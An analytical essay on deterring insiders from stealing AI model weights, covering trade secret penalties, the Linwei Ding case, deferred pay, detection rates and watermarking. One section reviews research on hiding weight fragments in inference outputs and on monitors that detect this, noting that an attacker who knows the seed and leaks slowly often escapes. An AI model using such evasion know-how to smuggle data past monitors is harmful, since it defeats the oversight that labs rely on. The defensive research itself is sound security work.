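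An employee who took a $7.8 million bribe could therefore face a fine of $15.6 million under either section. The court must also order the thief to compensate the victim, and the government can confiscate whatever the thief made from the crime. Confiscation moves the thief from the kept-gain condition to the lost-gain condition. The lab can also sue, and if the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice the ordinary damages. An attempt, such as selling to an undercover agent, carries the same maximum penalties as a completed theft.

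The two sections fit ideological leakers less well. Section 1832 applies only if the thief intends somebody other than the owner to benefit economically, and section 1831 requires a foreign government to be involved. An employee who posts the weights online on principle might fall outside both. Prosecutors could argue that the leaker meant businesses to use the model, or could use another statute, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the lab could still sue. But a lab is probably overestimating this person's *F* if it includes ten years in prison.

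### What courts impose

In *Red Scare?*, Fang and Li (2021) collected 253 cases brought under the Act between November 1996 and June 2021. Of the 419 defendants, 245 pleaded guilty or lost at trial. About 38 per cent of those 245 received only probation. The other 62 per cent went to prison for an average of 29 months, so the average across all 245 is about 18 months if probation counts as zero. The sample includes some companies, which can't go to prison, and people convicted only of other offences, so 18 months is a rough guide to the sentence a convicted thief should expect.

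The hypothetical lab prices a year in prison at $1 million, so 18 months costs the thief about $1.5 million. The statutory ten years would cost $6.8 million, after discounting at 10 per cent. A lab that used the statutory figure would overstate this part of *F* more than fourfold.

Sentences also bear little relation to the value of the secrets. Law360's *Recent Trade Secret Cases Show Sentencing Disparities* describes a former biotech chief executive who received 12 months and a day in a case exceeding $101 million. It compares him with a former teacher who received ten months for conspiring to steal the content of certification exams, in a case with restitution of $135,000. A Broadcom engineer who took secrets before he left and consulted them at a Chinese start-up got eight months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.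 Stealing military technology can bring a longer term. Chenguang Gong, who stole designs for detecting missile launches, received 46 months and a $100,000 fine, according to the department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

The penalty an employee can reasonably expect may also depend on their ethnicity. In Fang and Li's data, 78 per cent of guilty defendants with Chinese names went to prison, compared with 54 per cent of other guilty defendants, and average terms were 37 months and 25 months respectively. Kim (2018), in *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, found the same pattern in a smaller sample, with average sentences of 25 months for Chinese defendants and 11 months for defendants with Western names. Fang and Li also found that prosecutions of defendants with Chinese names failed more often, in 30 per cent of closed cases compared with 18 per cent for other defendants.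 They interpret this as evidence that prosecutors bring weaker cases against defendants with Chinese names.

Prison sentences can be short partly because the range that federal guidelines recommend for theft depends heavily on the financial loss the thief caused or intended. If no rival has used the stolen copy yet, prosecutors may struggle to prove any loss.

### The Linwei Ding case

This difficulty affected the sentence of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. According to NDTV Profit, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He is not known to have taken model weights, but the files included the designs of Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Mint reports that he allegedly had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office while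 he was in China promoting his start-up, Zhisuan.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). The maximum terms for these counts add up to 175 years.

In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, leaving a theoretical maximum sentence of 70 years. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge thought the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble"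 theft.

Ding's lawyers then asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. They argued that the guideline range was zero to six months, because Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors couldn't show that Ding intended any. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) notes that they relied on the judge's earlier findings that Ding had never built a product from the documents and seemed unable to get his start-up going. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge said that a term of zero to six months would not reflect the seriousness of the theft, and that a sentence without prison was hard to accept on deterrence grounds.

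Ding also has to pay a fine and a little over $189,000 in restitution. Mint and NDTV Profit put the fine at $25,000, citing the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500. Either fine would matter little to a well-paid engineer.

Ding's prison term is short compared with the statutory maximum but harsh by ordinary sentencing standards, at about twice the top of the guideline range. In the US Sentencing Commission's *Theft, Property Destruction & Fraud*, which covers all federal theft and fraud in fiscal year 2025, only 2 per cent of sentences were upward departures of this kind, while 40 per cent were downward departures. A thief whose plans went as badly as Ding's could reasonably have expected a shorter sentence.

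At the hypothetical lab's prices, Ding's year in prison costs about $1 million, and the restitution and larger fine add $214,000. The biggest item is his lost career, at $2.5 million. His lawyers told the court that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, that Zhisuan was defunct and that he might have to leave the United States. These items total $3.7 million, or nearly $4 million with legal fees. But the prison sentence came more than four years after the first upload, and at a discount rate of 10 per cent, a delay that long reduces the total by about a third.

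Someone who stole weights might get a longer sentence, because prosecutors could cite the cost of the training run as a measure of what the thief took. The defence could reply, as Ding's did, that the company still has the original and has lost no money. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments in a case about a frontier lab's weights, so a cautious lab should not assume a sentence much longer than those in past cases.

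Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 19 October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which it accused of giving Zhisuan seed money, and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus denies investing. The sanctions may include frozen American assets and banking restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

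Such sanctions do more to lower an insider's gain than to raise the penalty. An investor who could lose access to American banks has a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from, and a start-up that can't raise money is worth little to a thief who owns part of it. But the United States imposed the sanctions almost three years after Ding left Google. It had first used the law behind them only in February 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, so Ding's backers had no precedent to worry about.

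### Why harsher laws may add little

Congress could raise the maximum penalties, but a court can't collect a fine larger than a person's assets. Economists call this limit limited liability. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses its effects, mainly for accidents. Someone with $3 million in assets who might cause $50 million of harm will treat the possible liability as $3 million, and so will take too little care. An insider with the same assets has no reason to fear a $50 million fine more than a $5 million one, and has less to fear from either if the money is hidden abroad.

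A standard economic argument for prison is that it can punish people who can't pay, but the authorities have to be able to arrest them. Fang and Li counted 33 fugitives among their 419 defendants, or about 8 per cent. NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* describes one software engineer, Wang Weibao, who fled to China shortly after investigators searched his home in 2018. Flight doesn't prove guilt, though. Fang and Li describe a former Texas Instruments employee who stayed in China for years after her indictment, then returned for trial, where a jury acquitted her on every count.

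Even a small chance of escape can undo the hypothetical lab's deterrent. If 8 per cent of thieves facing a sanction would get away and lose only their unvested stock, the average penalty drops from $12 million to $11.68 million. That lowers the expected penalty to $3.92 million, which is less than the $4 million gain. An insider whose buyer has promised a home and a job abroad has a much higher chance of escape than 8 per cent.

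Organisations that benefit from a theft can be out of prosecutors' reach too. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its charges against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, after 15 years. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* notes that the dismissal was "with prejudice", so prosecutors can't bring the same charges again.

Harsher penalties may also make punishment less likely. James Andreoni, in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991), argued that jurors require stronger evidence when the penalty is severe because they worry more about convicting an innocent person. A harsher law deters less if it reduces the chance of conviction enough to lower the expected penalty. At the hypothetical lab, suppose doubling *F* to $24 million cut the chance that a sanction follows detection from 0.8 to 0.35. The overall chance of sanction would fall from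 0.336 to 0.147, and the expected penalty from $4.03 million to $3.53 million.

The jury in the Ding case convicted him on all the charges, and the heavier espionage counts failed only because the statute requires proof about a foreign government, so the case isn't an example of Andreoni's effect. If anything, Fang and Li's data point the other way. In closed cases, about half of the espionage counts ended in a finding of guilt, compared with about 30 per cent of the theft counts. However, only 17 defendants in those cases faced espionage counts, and prosecutors need senior approval to bring them, so they may save them for stronger cases. Plea bargains, in which prosecutors often drop some counts, also distort the comparison. These figures don't show whether Andreoni's effect is large enough to matter here.

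### When an employee is about to leave

Unvested stock makes up two thirds of the hypothetical lab's penalty and doesn't depend on a court, but it shrinks as the shares vest. If an employee's $8 million vests in equal yearly amounts over four years, and the lab grants no more, the threat weakens as follows.

| Years of vesting left | Penalty | Chance of sanction needed if the thief keeps the gain | Chance needed if the thief loses it |
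|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $12 million | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | $10 million | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 2 | $8 million | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | $6 million | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0 | $4 million | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The lab has a 0.336 chance of sanctioning a thief. If the thief would keep the gain even if sanctioned, this deters theft only while all four years of stock are outstanding. If the thief would lose the gain, it deters theft until about two years of stock are left.

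Once all the stock has vested, the penalty equals the $4 million gain, so a sanction deters a thief who keeps the gain only if it is certain. The lab can't guarantee a sanction. Auditing everyone could raise the chance to 0.56, but that is enough only if the thief would also lose the gain. The statutory maximum of ten years in prison, instead of one, wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would raise the penalty to $9.8 million at most and the lab would still need at least a 0.41 chance of sanction.

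Economists sometimes call this the last-day problem, because the threat of losing a job doesn't deter someone on their last day in it. The problem can start well before then, because employees know they plan to leave before the lab finds out. An employee with a firm offer elsewhere has already accepted losing any stock that won't vest in time. If the new employer has agreed to replace that stock, as companies competing for engineers often do, the employee loses nothing by giving it up. Ding was in roughly this position when he downloaded the files shortly before resigning.

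Annual stock grants keep the unvested balance high for people who want to stay. Paying more than other employers also gives those people something to lose. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), modelled firms that can't watch their workers all the time and so pay above the market rate to make dismissal costly. In their model, the extra pay has to be larger when monitoring is weaker or when workers are likely to leave soon for other reasons.

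Extra pay is an expensive deterrent. An employee who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year and has a 15 per cent chance of leaving in any year values a permanent pay premium at about four times its yearly amount. To create an $8 million penalty, the hypothetical lab would have to pay each of its 200 people $2 million a year more than they could earn elsewhere, or $400 million a year in total. By comparison, its 120 audits cost $6 million a year. High pay may be worthwhile for recruitment, and it reduces the number of people who leave, but an employee on their last day has no future premium to lose.

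### Bonds and deferred pay

To deter an employee on the last day of work, a penalty has to last beyond the job. Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed such a penalty in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) to stop police officers and other officials from taking bribes. On joining, an official would post a bond roughly equal to the value of the temptation to misbehave. The official would receive the interest each year as extra salary and get the bond back on retirement, but would lose it if dismissed for misconduct. An honest official loses nothing over a career, because the interest compensates for the wait.

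A departing employee at the hypothetical lab, whose other losses come to $4 million, would need a further $7.9 million at stake in the form of a bond. The total penalty would then be $11.9 million, which at a 0.336 chance of sanction gives an expected penalty of $4 million. If detection destroys the gain, a bond of $3.9 million is enough. The lab would have to hold the bond after the employee leaves for long enough that an audit could find a theft from the final weeks. If it audited everyone who left, the chance of sanction for leavers would be 0.56 and the bond could fall to $3.1 million, even for a thief who keeps the gain.

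Few new employees could put up $7.9 million in cash, so limited liability is a problem here too. An AI lab can get around this by deferring part of what it already pays. For example, it could deliver some of each stock grant two years after the employee leaves, if no audit has found a theft. The lab would need to write that condition into the grant from the start, because employment law often protects pay that employees have already earned.

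Deferred pay also gives the lab a motive to find former employees guilty, because each guilty finding saves it $7.9 million. Staff have reason to worry about this after the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit terms, which put departing employees' vested equity at risk. An outside trustee could hold the shares, and an arbitrator could decide whether to cancel them, so that the lab gains nothing from a false accusation.

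The deterrent effect of deferred stock depends on what the employee expects it to be worth. An engineer who expects the lab's shares to lose half their value will value a $7.9 million bond at $3.95 million, and the threat of losing it will again be too weak if the engineer can keep the gain from the theft. Cash held by a trustee avoids that risk, but the lab then has to set aside nearly $1.6 billion for its 200 people.

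## Measuring the chance that a thief is caught

A lab can look up how much unvested stock an employee holds, but it has no record of how often it would catch a thief. The hypothetical lab's *p* of 0.336 barely exceeds the 1/3 it needs if a thief keeps the gain, so a small error in measuring *p* can lead the lab to believe the threat works when it doesn't.

### The steps from theft to sanction

An audit ends in punishment only if the lab's systems record the theft, an auditor examines the record and recognises the theft, and the lab then identifies the right person and imposes a sanction. The audit rate *a* covers the examination, *s* covers the sanction, and the detection chance *d* combines recording, recognition and identification. The table splits the hypothetical lab's *d* of 0.7 into those three parts, again with invented figures.

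| Step | Chance, given that the earlier steps succeeded | Thefts remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems record the act | 0.90 | 900 |
| An auditor examines the record | 0.60 | 540 |
| The auditor recognises a theft | 0.89 | 480 |
| The lab identifies the right person | 0.88 | 420 |
| A sanction follows | 0.80 | 336 |

Because the chances are multiplied together, the lab gains most by improving the step that fails most often. Perfect logging would raise *p* only to 0.37, while auditing everyone would raise it to 0.56.

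Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if the lab measures each step on the kind of theft for which the earlier steps succeeded. If it tests its auditors on obvious transfers and tests identification on accounts that only one person uses, the product will overstate the chance of catching a careful thief.

### Estimating each step

The audit rate is easy to measure because the lab knows whom it audited. To estimate *d*, the lab can stage thefts. An authorised employee moves a dummy file that resembles the weights, without warning the monitoring team. The lab then checks whether the logs recorded the transfer, whether an auditor who saw the logs recognised it as a theft, and whether the auditor named the right person.

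Estimates from staged thefts are rough unless there are many of them. Suppose the hypothetical lab audits 20 and catches 14. Its best estimate of *d* is 0.7, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.88, which puts *p* between 0.22 and 0.42. If it catches 70 out of 100, the range for *p* narrows to between 0.29 and 0.38. That whole range is above the threshold of 1/4 for deterring a thief who loses the gain, but it may not be enough to deter one who keeps it.

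More testing won't settle that question at a reasonable cost. The lab needs a *d* of at least 0.694, and if the true value is 0.7, telling them apart would take about 26,000 staged thefts. The lab would do better to widen its margin. If it audited all 200 people, for an extra $4 million a year, even the low estimate from 20 tests would give a *p* of 0.37.

Red-team exercises, in which specialists try to steal a stand-in for the weights by any method within agreed limits, are better at finding routes that nobody thought to log. They are expensive, so a lab will run only a few. Even if the lab catches the red team three times out of three, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37 per cent.

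Staged thieves also differ from real ones because they have permission, which may make them bolder, and few have spent years learning which records the auditors ignore. Auditors who know that tests are under way may look harder than usual. For these reasons, the measured detection rate is probably higher than the chance of catching an experienced insider who is willing to wait.

A lab can't stage a punishment, so it has to estimate *s* from how it handled other kinds of serious breaches. If it punished eight of the last ten people it caught, the estimate of *s* is 0.8, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.97. Combining the low ends for *d* and *s* gives a *p* of 0.12, and combining the high ends gives 0.52. The true value is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the expected penalty ranges from $1.5 million to $6.2 million between them, and the $4 million gain falls within that range.

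Past incidents can also help a lab estimate *d*, even though it knows only about the ones it found, if it compares two ways of finding them. Suppose colleagues' tips exposed eight unapproved file transfers last year, all by people whom the lab also audited, and the audits independently found four of the eight. That suggests that audits detect about half of such transfers. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The lab's estimate is probably too high, because some transfers are likely to be hard for both colleagues and auditors to notice. It is also based more on careless engineers than on thieves, but the engineers may be the closest comparison available.

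### Why most alerts concern innocent people

Even a good detector mostly flags innocent people when thieves are rare. Suppose one of the hypothetical lab's 200 employees is a thief, and the lab checks everyone with a test that flags 70 per cent of thieves and 1 per cent of innocent people. On average, the test produces 0.7 true alerts and 1.99 false alarms, so about 26 per cent of the alerts (0.7/2.69) are true. This percentage depends heavily on the share of thieves in the population, called the base rate.

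| Situation | True alerts a year | False alarms a year | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thief a year, one check each | 0.70 | 1.99 | 26% |
| One thief every ten years, one check each | 0.07 | 2.00 | 3% |
| One thief a year, monthly checks with 1% false alarms each time | 0.70 | 23.9 | 3% |
| One thief a year, and a second test confirms each alert | 0.49 | 0.02 | 96% |

For the monthly row, we assume that the checks together still find 70 per cent of thieves. The lab needs to know whether a vendor's advertised 1 per cent false-alarm rate is per employee per year, per month or per file transfer.

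The last row assumes that the second test is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. This is optimistic if both tests use the same logs, because both would flag an engineer whose work is unusual but legitimate. Requiring confirmation also misses more thieves, lowering *d* from 0.7 to 0.49 and *p* to 0.235, which is too low to deter even a thief who would lose the gain if caught. A human investigation that adds new evidence, such as the manager's explanation of what the transfer was for, may remove false alarms without missing as many thieves.

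The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed whether government agencies should screen staff with lie detectors. In its well-known example, ten of 10,000 employees are spies and the test is fairly accurate. If the agency sets the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent employees also fail, so about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. With a higher threshold for failing someone, only 39 innocent employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

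Three quarters of the hypothetical lab's alerts are false, even though its test is much better than that polygraph. An alert therefore justifies investigating someone but is far too weak to justify dismissing them. Punishing employees on alerts alone would also weaken their incentive to be honest.

### Detecting insiders from their activity logs

*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026), from the University of Illinois Chicago, models detection as a game between staff and a committee of reviewers, who may be people or programs. The system gives every user a low initial suspicion level and updates it daily from records of logins, files, email, devices and web use. Each reviewer recommends doing nothing, watching more closely, escalating or suspending access. In a correlated equilibrium, a coordinator gives each participant a private recommendation, and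 nobody gains by ignoring it as long as the others follow theirs. In medium-risk cases the system takes the reviewers' median recommendation, so a corrupt minority can't push the outcome beyond what honest reviewers proposed.

The rarer thieves are, the longer such a system needs to identify one. At the hypothetical lab, with one thief among 200 people, the odds that a given person is the thief start at 1 to 199. To become 75 per cent sure, the lab needs odds of 3 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by 597. That takes about 16 days if each day's logs multiply the odds by 1.5, and about 131 days if a patient thief keeps the daily factor down to 1.05. Either is far too slow to stop a theft that takes hours, but fast enough if output limits stretch the theft over years, as RAND's quota for researchers would.

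The Chicago researchers tested their system on simulated company logs with 4,000 users, five of them malicious, and a committee of 25 reviewers. With three reviewers compromised, the system intervened against 28.3 per cent of the malicious users before any data left, and it flagged 1.54 per cent of the innocent users at some point. With nine compromised, it intervened against 17.5 per cent of the malicious users in time and flagged 1.58 per cent of the innocent ones. A machine-learning detector trained on data with the same imbalance between malicious and innocent users missed every malicious user in the runs with three compromised reviewers. Another detector, which tracks chains of suspicious events, raised its alerts at almost the same time as the data left.

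Those percentages mean that the system flagged about 62 innocent users and caught only one or two of the five malicious users in time. Even if it eventually flagged all five, more than 90 per cent of the people it flagged would be innocent.

An employee can be punished even if the theft is detected late, so 28.3 per cent is too low a figure to use for *d*. At the same setting, the system intervened on average about half a day after data began to leave. That delay would be far too long to keep weights secret, but short enough to punish somebody who hasn't fled.

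Detection speed also depends on an assumption about how thieves behave. The simulated insiders overvalue immediate rewards and escalate impulsively. When the researchers removed that bias, detection came 1.7 to 4.5 days later. They acknowledge that a patient insider could stay within the normal variation in the logs, but only by taking data more slowly, and argue that documented insiders don't behave that way. But documented insiders are only those who got caught, and impulsive ones may be easier to catch.

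### Checking what leaves through inference servers

Some researchers have instead focused on theft through inference servers. These servers run a model to answer customers, so they hold the weights and also have to send out text all day. Someone who takes control of one could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed a defence that relies on a lab's ability to predict its own model's answers. A model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a separate, trusted server can run the same prompt with the same seed and compare the results.

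The two answers won't always match, because tiny rounding differences between machines sometimes change a token. The defence therefore scores how plausibly honest computation could have produced each token. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues found that this defence would limit hidden data to under 0.5 per cent of the information sent out, slowing a thief more than 200-fold. With one terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

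The number of false alarms this produces is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, while its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, which is a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to each token, the first figure allows up to ten false flags in a 1,000-token answer, and the second allows one in every ten such answers.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, dealt with the problem of checking again and again. A test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, applied to 250 honest answers, has a 92 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. Their monitor instead keeps a running score for the server. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

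1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* is the size of the bet.

Suppose *q* is 0.1 and *λ* is 5. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. If 10 per cent of answers are suspicious, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so an honest server's score does not grow on average. If 40 per cent are suspicious, the score typically passes 200 after about 20 answers. The alarm sounds at 200 because an honest server's score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5 per cent for a bad estimate of *q* brings the limit on the chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent.

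The real monitor averages seven such scores, each using a different definition of a suspicious mismatch. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried it on four models. Each test used 1,000 streams of 250 answers, resampled from recorded ones. The monitor always caught an attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and never raised a false alarm. An attacker who knew the seed and leaked more slowly often escaped. Of the 12 combinations of model and leak rate tested, there were three in which the monitor caught this attacker every time, three in which it sometimes did, and six in which it never did. Longer monitoring might expose some of these leaks, and leaking this slowly would delay the theft of a whole model, but a small secret such as a password could still get out.

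They also tested the 2025 scoring rule as a simple alarm that goes off at the first token the rule classes as dangerous. It went off for at least 98 per cent of the honest streams and for none of the streams from the attacker without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine flags over time, so this result counts against one way of using their rule but does not refute their limit on leakage. The newer monitor's guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and machines resemble those used to set it up.

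A lab can't take its *d* from either result, because both cover only theft through the model's answers to customers. Rinberg and colleagues also mention stolen backups and compromised development systems, and an insider who is allowed to copy the file has no need to smuggle it out through answers. Suppose a lab would catch 95 per cent of thefts through its inference servers but only 40 per cent of thefts from backups. An insider who knows this will choose the backups, so *d* is 0.4 for that person, and an average of the two rates would be too high.

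### Tracing a leaked copy to its source

A lab can sometimes identify a thief without an audit if the stolen weights turn up and the lab had marked each copy differently. *DeepMarks* (Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, 2019) does this by training a finished model a little further, so that its weights carry a hidden binary code that differs for each recipient. The owner can then read the code from a leaked file. Several recipients might combine their copies to obscure the marks, so the method uses codes designed to reveal who contributed.

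Eight bits are enough to give 200 people different codes, but a longer code can still be identified after some of its bits change. Suppose each person gets a random 128-bit code, and later training or compression flips a tenth of the bits in the stolen copy. The altered code will still match the original in about 115 places, while an unrelated code will match it in about 64. If the lab requires at least 100 matches, the chance that any innocent person's code reaches that threshold is below one in ten million. Fingerprints therefore avoid the base-rate problem that activity logs have.

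Often the lab won't have a suspicious model's weights and can only send it questions online. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt. If the suspicious model gives that answer, this shows that it descends from the lab's model. To learn whose copy leaked, the lab would need a different secret prompt for each copy.

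A mark identifies a copy, but it may not identify the person who took it. If all 200 employees work with one file on a server, they all share its mark. To tell them apart, the lab has to add a new mark whenever somebody makes a copy, which is manageable if few people are allowed to, as under RAND's limit of 20. A thief may also have used a colleague's copy, so the lab still needs access records to connect the mark to the thief. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described the file in his company's leak as watermarked, but he did not say whether the mark had led the company to the source.

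Fingerprints do most to deter employees who want to publish the weights. At the hypothetical lab, audits miss 58 per cent of thefts. Suppose the lab can trace 80 per cent of the copies that surface, and punishes 80 per cent of the thieves it identifies. For a public leak, which always surfaces, *p* rises from 0.336 to 0.71, and the expected penalty rises from $4 million to $8.5 million. If only half of stolen copies surface, *p* is 0.52. If the weights go to a foreign government that runs the model in secret, *p* stays at 0.336. Fingerprints deter only employees who know they exist, but the lab should keep how they work secret.

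### The recording device at OpenAI

A criminal case from autumn 2026 shows these steps at a frontier lab, although it concerns a hidden microphone rather than weights. Prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with illegally intercepting conversations, and he has pleaded not guilty.

OpenAI staff found the device around 30 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report, attributes the discovery to a routine check. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there for about two days.

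Detection within two days would be quick, but the recording may have gone on for much longer. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that prosecutors later found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations, from throughout September, on the engineer's computer. If prosecutors are right, the device had been in place for two days that time, but the recording had gone unnoticed for weeks.

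The microphone hidden in toilet paper left little doubt that somebody had done something wrong, but the room had no camera to show who. Cameras elsewhere had filmed the engineer near the room on nearly a dozen occasions that month, although he had no authority to use it, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). Plenty of other people presumably walked past too, so this footage alone was weak evidence.

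OpenAI said it used its own AI models to identify the device and its origin, which led it to a specific employee, but it gave no details of the method. The complaint also cites computer queries, which the Los Angeles Times describes in *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). The engineer allegedly asked a workplace tool which rooms the company's leaders met in. Someone also used an account associated with a member of his family to ask a chatbot how to capture audio and encrypt a memory card, so investigators still had to establish who typed the questions.

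OpenAI then put a camera in the conference room. The FBI says the camera filmed the engineer entering and checking behind the television. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* dates this footage to 5 October. According to the complaint, staff also opened an unattended bag in another room that week and found his wallet, his identification and a similar device. If these accounts are accurate, they connect him to the device far more closely than the earlier footage does. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, nine days after the first device was found, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

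OpenAI could not have established on its own what was recorded. The device's contents were encrypted, and the company recovered no files from the memory card. The recordings were discovered only when federal investigators examined the engineer's own devices, which an employer usually has no power to search. A lab that relies only on its own audits may identify a suspect without knowing what was taken. OpenAI has said it has no indication that the engineer took model weights, source code or customer data.

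It is uncertain whether he will face criminal punishment. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage or trade-secret theft, but days later they told the court they had found trade-secret material on his computer. His lawyers have described him as an over-curious tinkerer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that a judge released him on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors are trying to revoke, and that the charge carries up to five years in prison. His trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

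## Testing whether audit errors defeat deterrence

The calculations so far assume that the lab never punishes an innocent employee. Real audits sometimes lead to wrongful sanctions, which weaken deterrence because employees who might be punished even if they don't steal have less to lose by stealing.

### The condition with wrongful sanctions

Let *p*₀ be the yearly chance that the lab wrongly sanctions an honest employee. That employee expects to lose *p*₀*F*, while a thief who keeps the gain expects *G* − *pF*. Honesty is at least as good when −*p*₀*F* ≥ *G* − *pF*, or

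(*p* − *p*₀)*F* ≥ *G*.

The threat's power to deter therefore depends on how much stealing raises an employee's chance of punishment. If a lab punished 34 per cent of thieves and 34 per cent of innocent employees, even an enormous penalty would deter nobody.

If the hypothetical lab wrongly sanctions 1 per cent of its honest staff each year, the left side is (0.336 − 0.01) × $12 million, or $3.912 million, which is $88,000 less than the gain. A thief expects to end up $32,000 worse off and an honest employee $120,000 worse off, so theft is the better choice financially.

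The lab can tolerate a *p*₀ of at most 0.27 per cent, or about one wrongful sanction every two years among 200 people. Even if it could recognise every wrongful sanction, it would have to go more than five and a half years without one to be 95 per cent confident of meeting that limit.

Because thieves are rare, most of the people the lab punishes would be innocent, about six in seven if one employee a year steals.

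Errors matter much less if a sanction also takes away the thief's gain. The condition for deterrence becomes (*p* − *p*₀)*F* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*, and the right side is only $2.656 million. The lab could then wrongly sanction up to 11 per cent of its honest staff each year and still deter theft.

### Restoring deterrence with more audits

More audits catch more thieves but also produce more wrongful sanctions. At the current audit rate of 0.6, a *p*₀ of 1 per cent means that the lab wrongly sanctions one in 60 of the innocent people it audits. If that proportion stays the same as the audit rate *a* changes, *p* is 0.56*a* and *p*₀ is *a*/60, so the gap between them is 0.543*a*. The gap reaches the required 1/3 when *a* is about 0.61, which means 123 audits a year instead of 120.

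If the gap is still below *G*/*F* when the lab audits everyone, no audit rate will deter theft. This would happen at the hypothetical lab if it sanctioned more than 22.7 per cent of the innocent people it audited. The limit is much lower for a lab that is reluctant to punish. Suppose it punished only half the thieves it found and 2 per cent of the innocent people it audited. Auditing everyone would produce a gap of 0.35 − 0.02 = 0.33, which is just too small. Without the errors, the gap would be 0.35, which is enough to deter theft.

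Errors also reduce the largest bribe that the lab can deter. If it audited everyone every year, the lab could deter prepaid bribes of up to $6.52 million, compared with $6.72 million if it never wrongly sanctioned anyone.

### The economics of judicial error

Economists worked out this condition for courts. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, credit Ivan Png with showing in 1986 that convicting the innocent weakens deterrence just as acquitting the guilty does. In their model, the authorities detect a person with some probability, then acquit a guilty person with probability *ε*ₐ or convict an innocent one with probability *ε*꜀. The effective chance of punishment is the chance of detection multiplied by (1 − *ε*ₐ − *ε*꜀).

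At the hypothetical lab, 44 per cent of audited thieves escape and 1.67 per cent of audited innocent people are punished, so the formula gives 0.6 × (1 − 0.44 − 0.0167) = 0.326, as before. Cutting either error rate by one percentage point adds $72,000 to the deterrent. Both errors weaken the deterrent if the lab can commit to its audits, but they can sometimes help a lab that can't.

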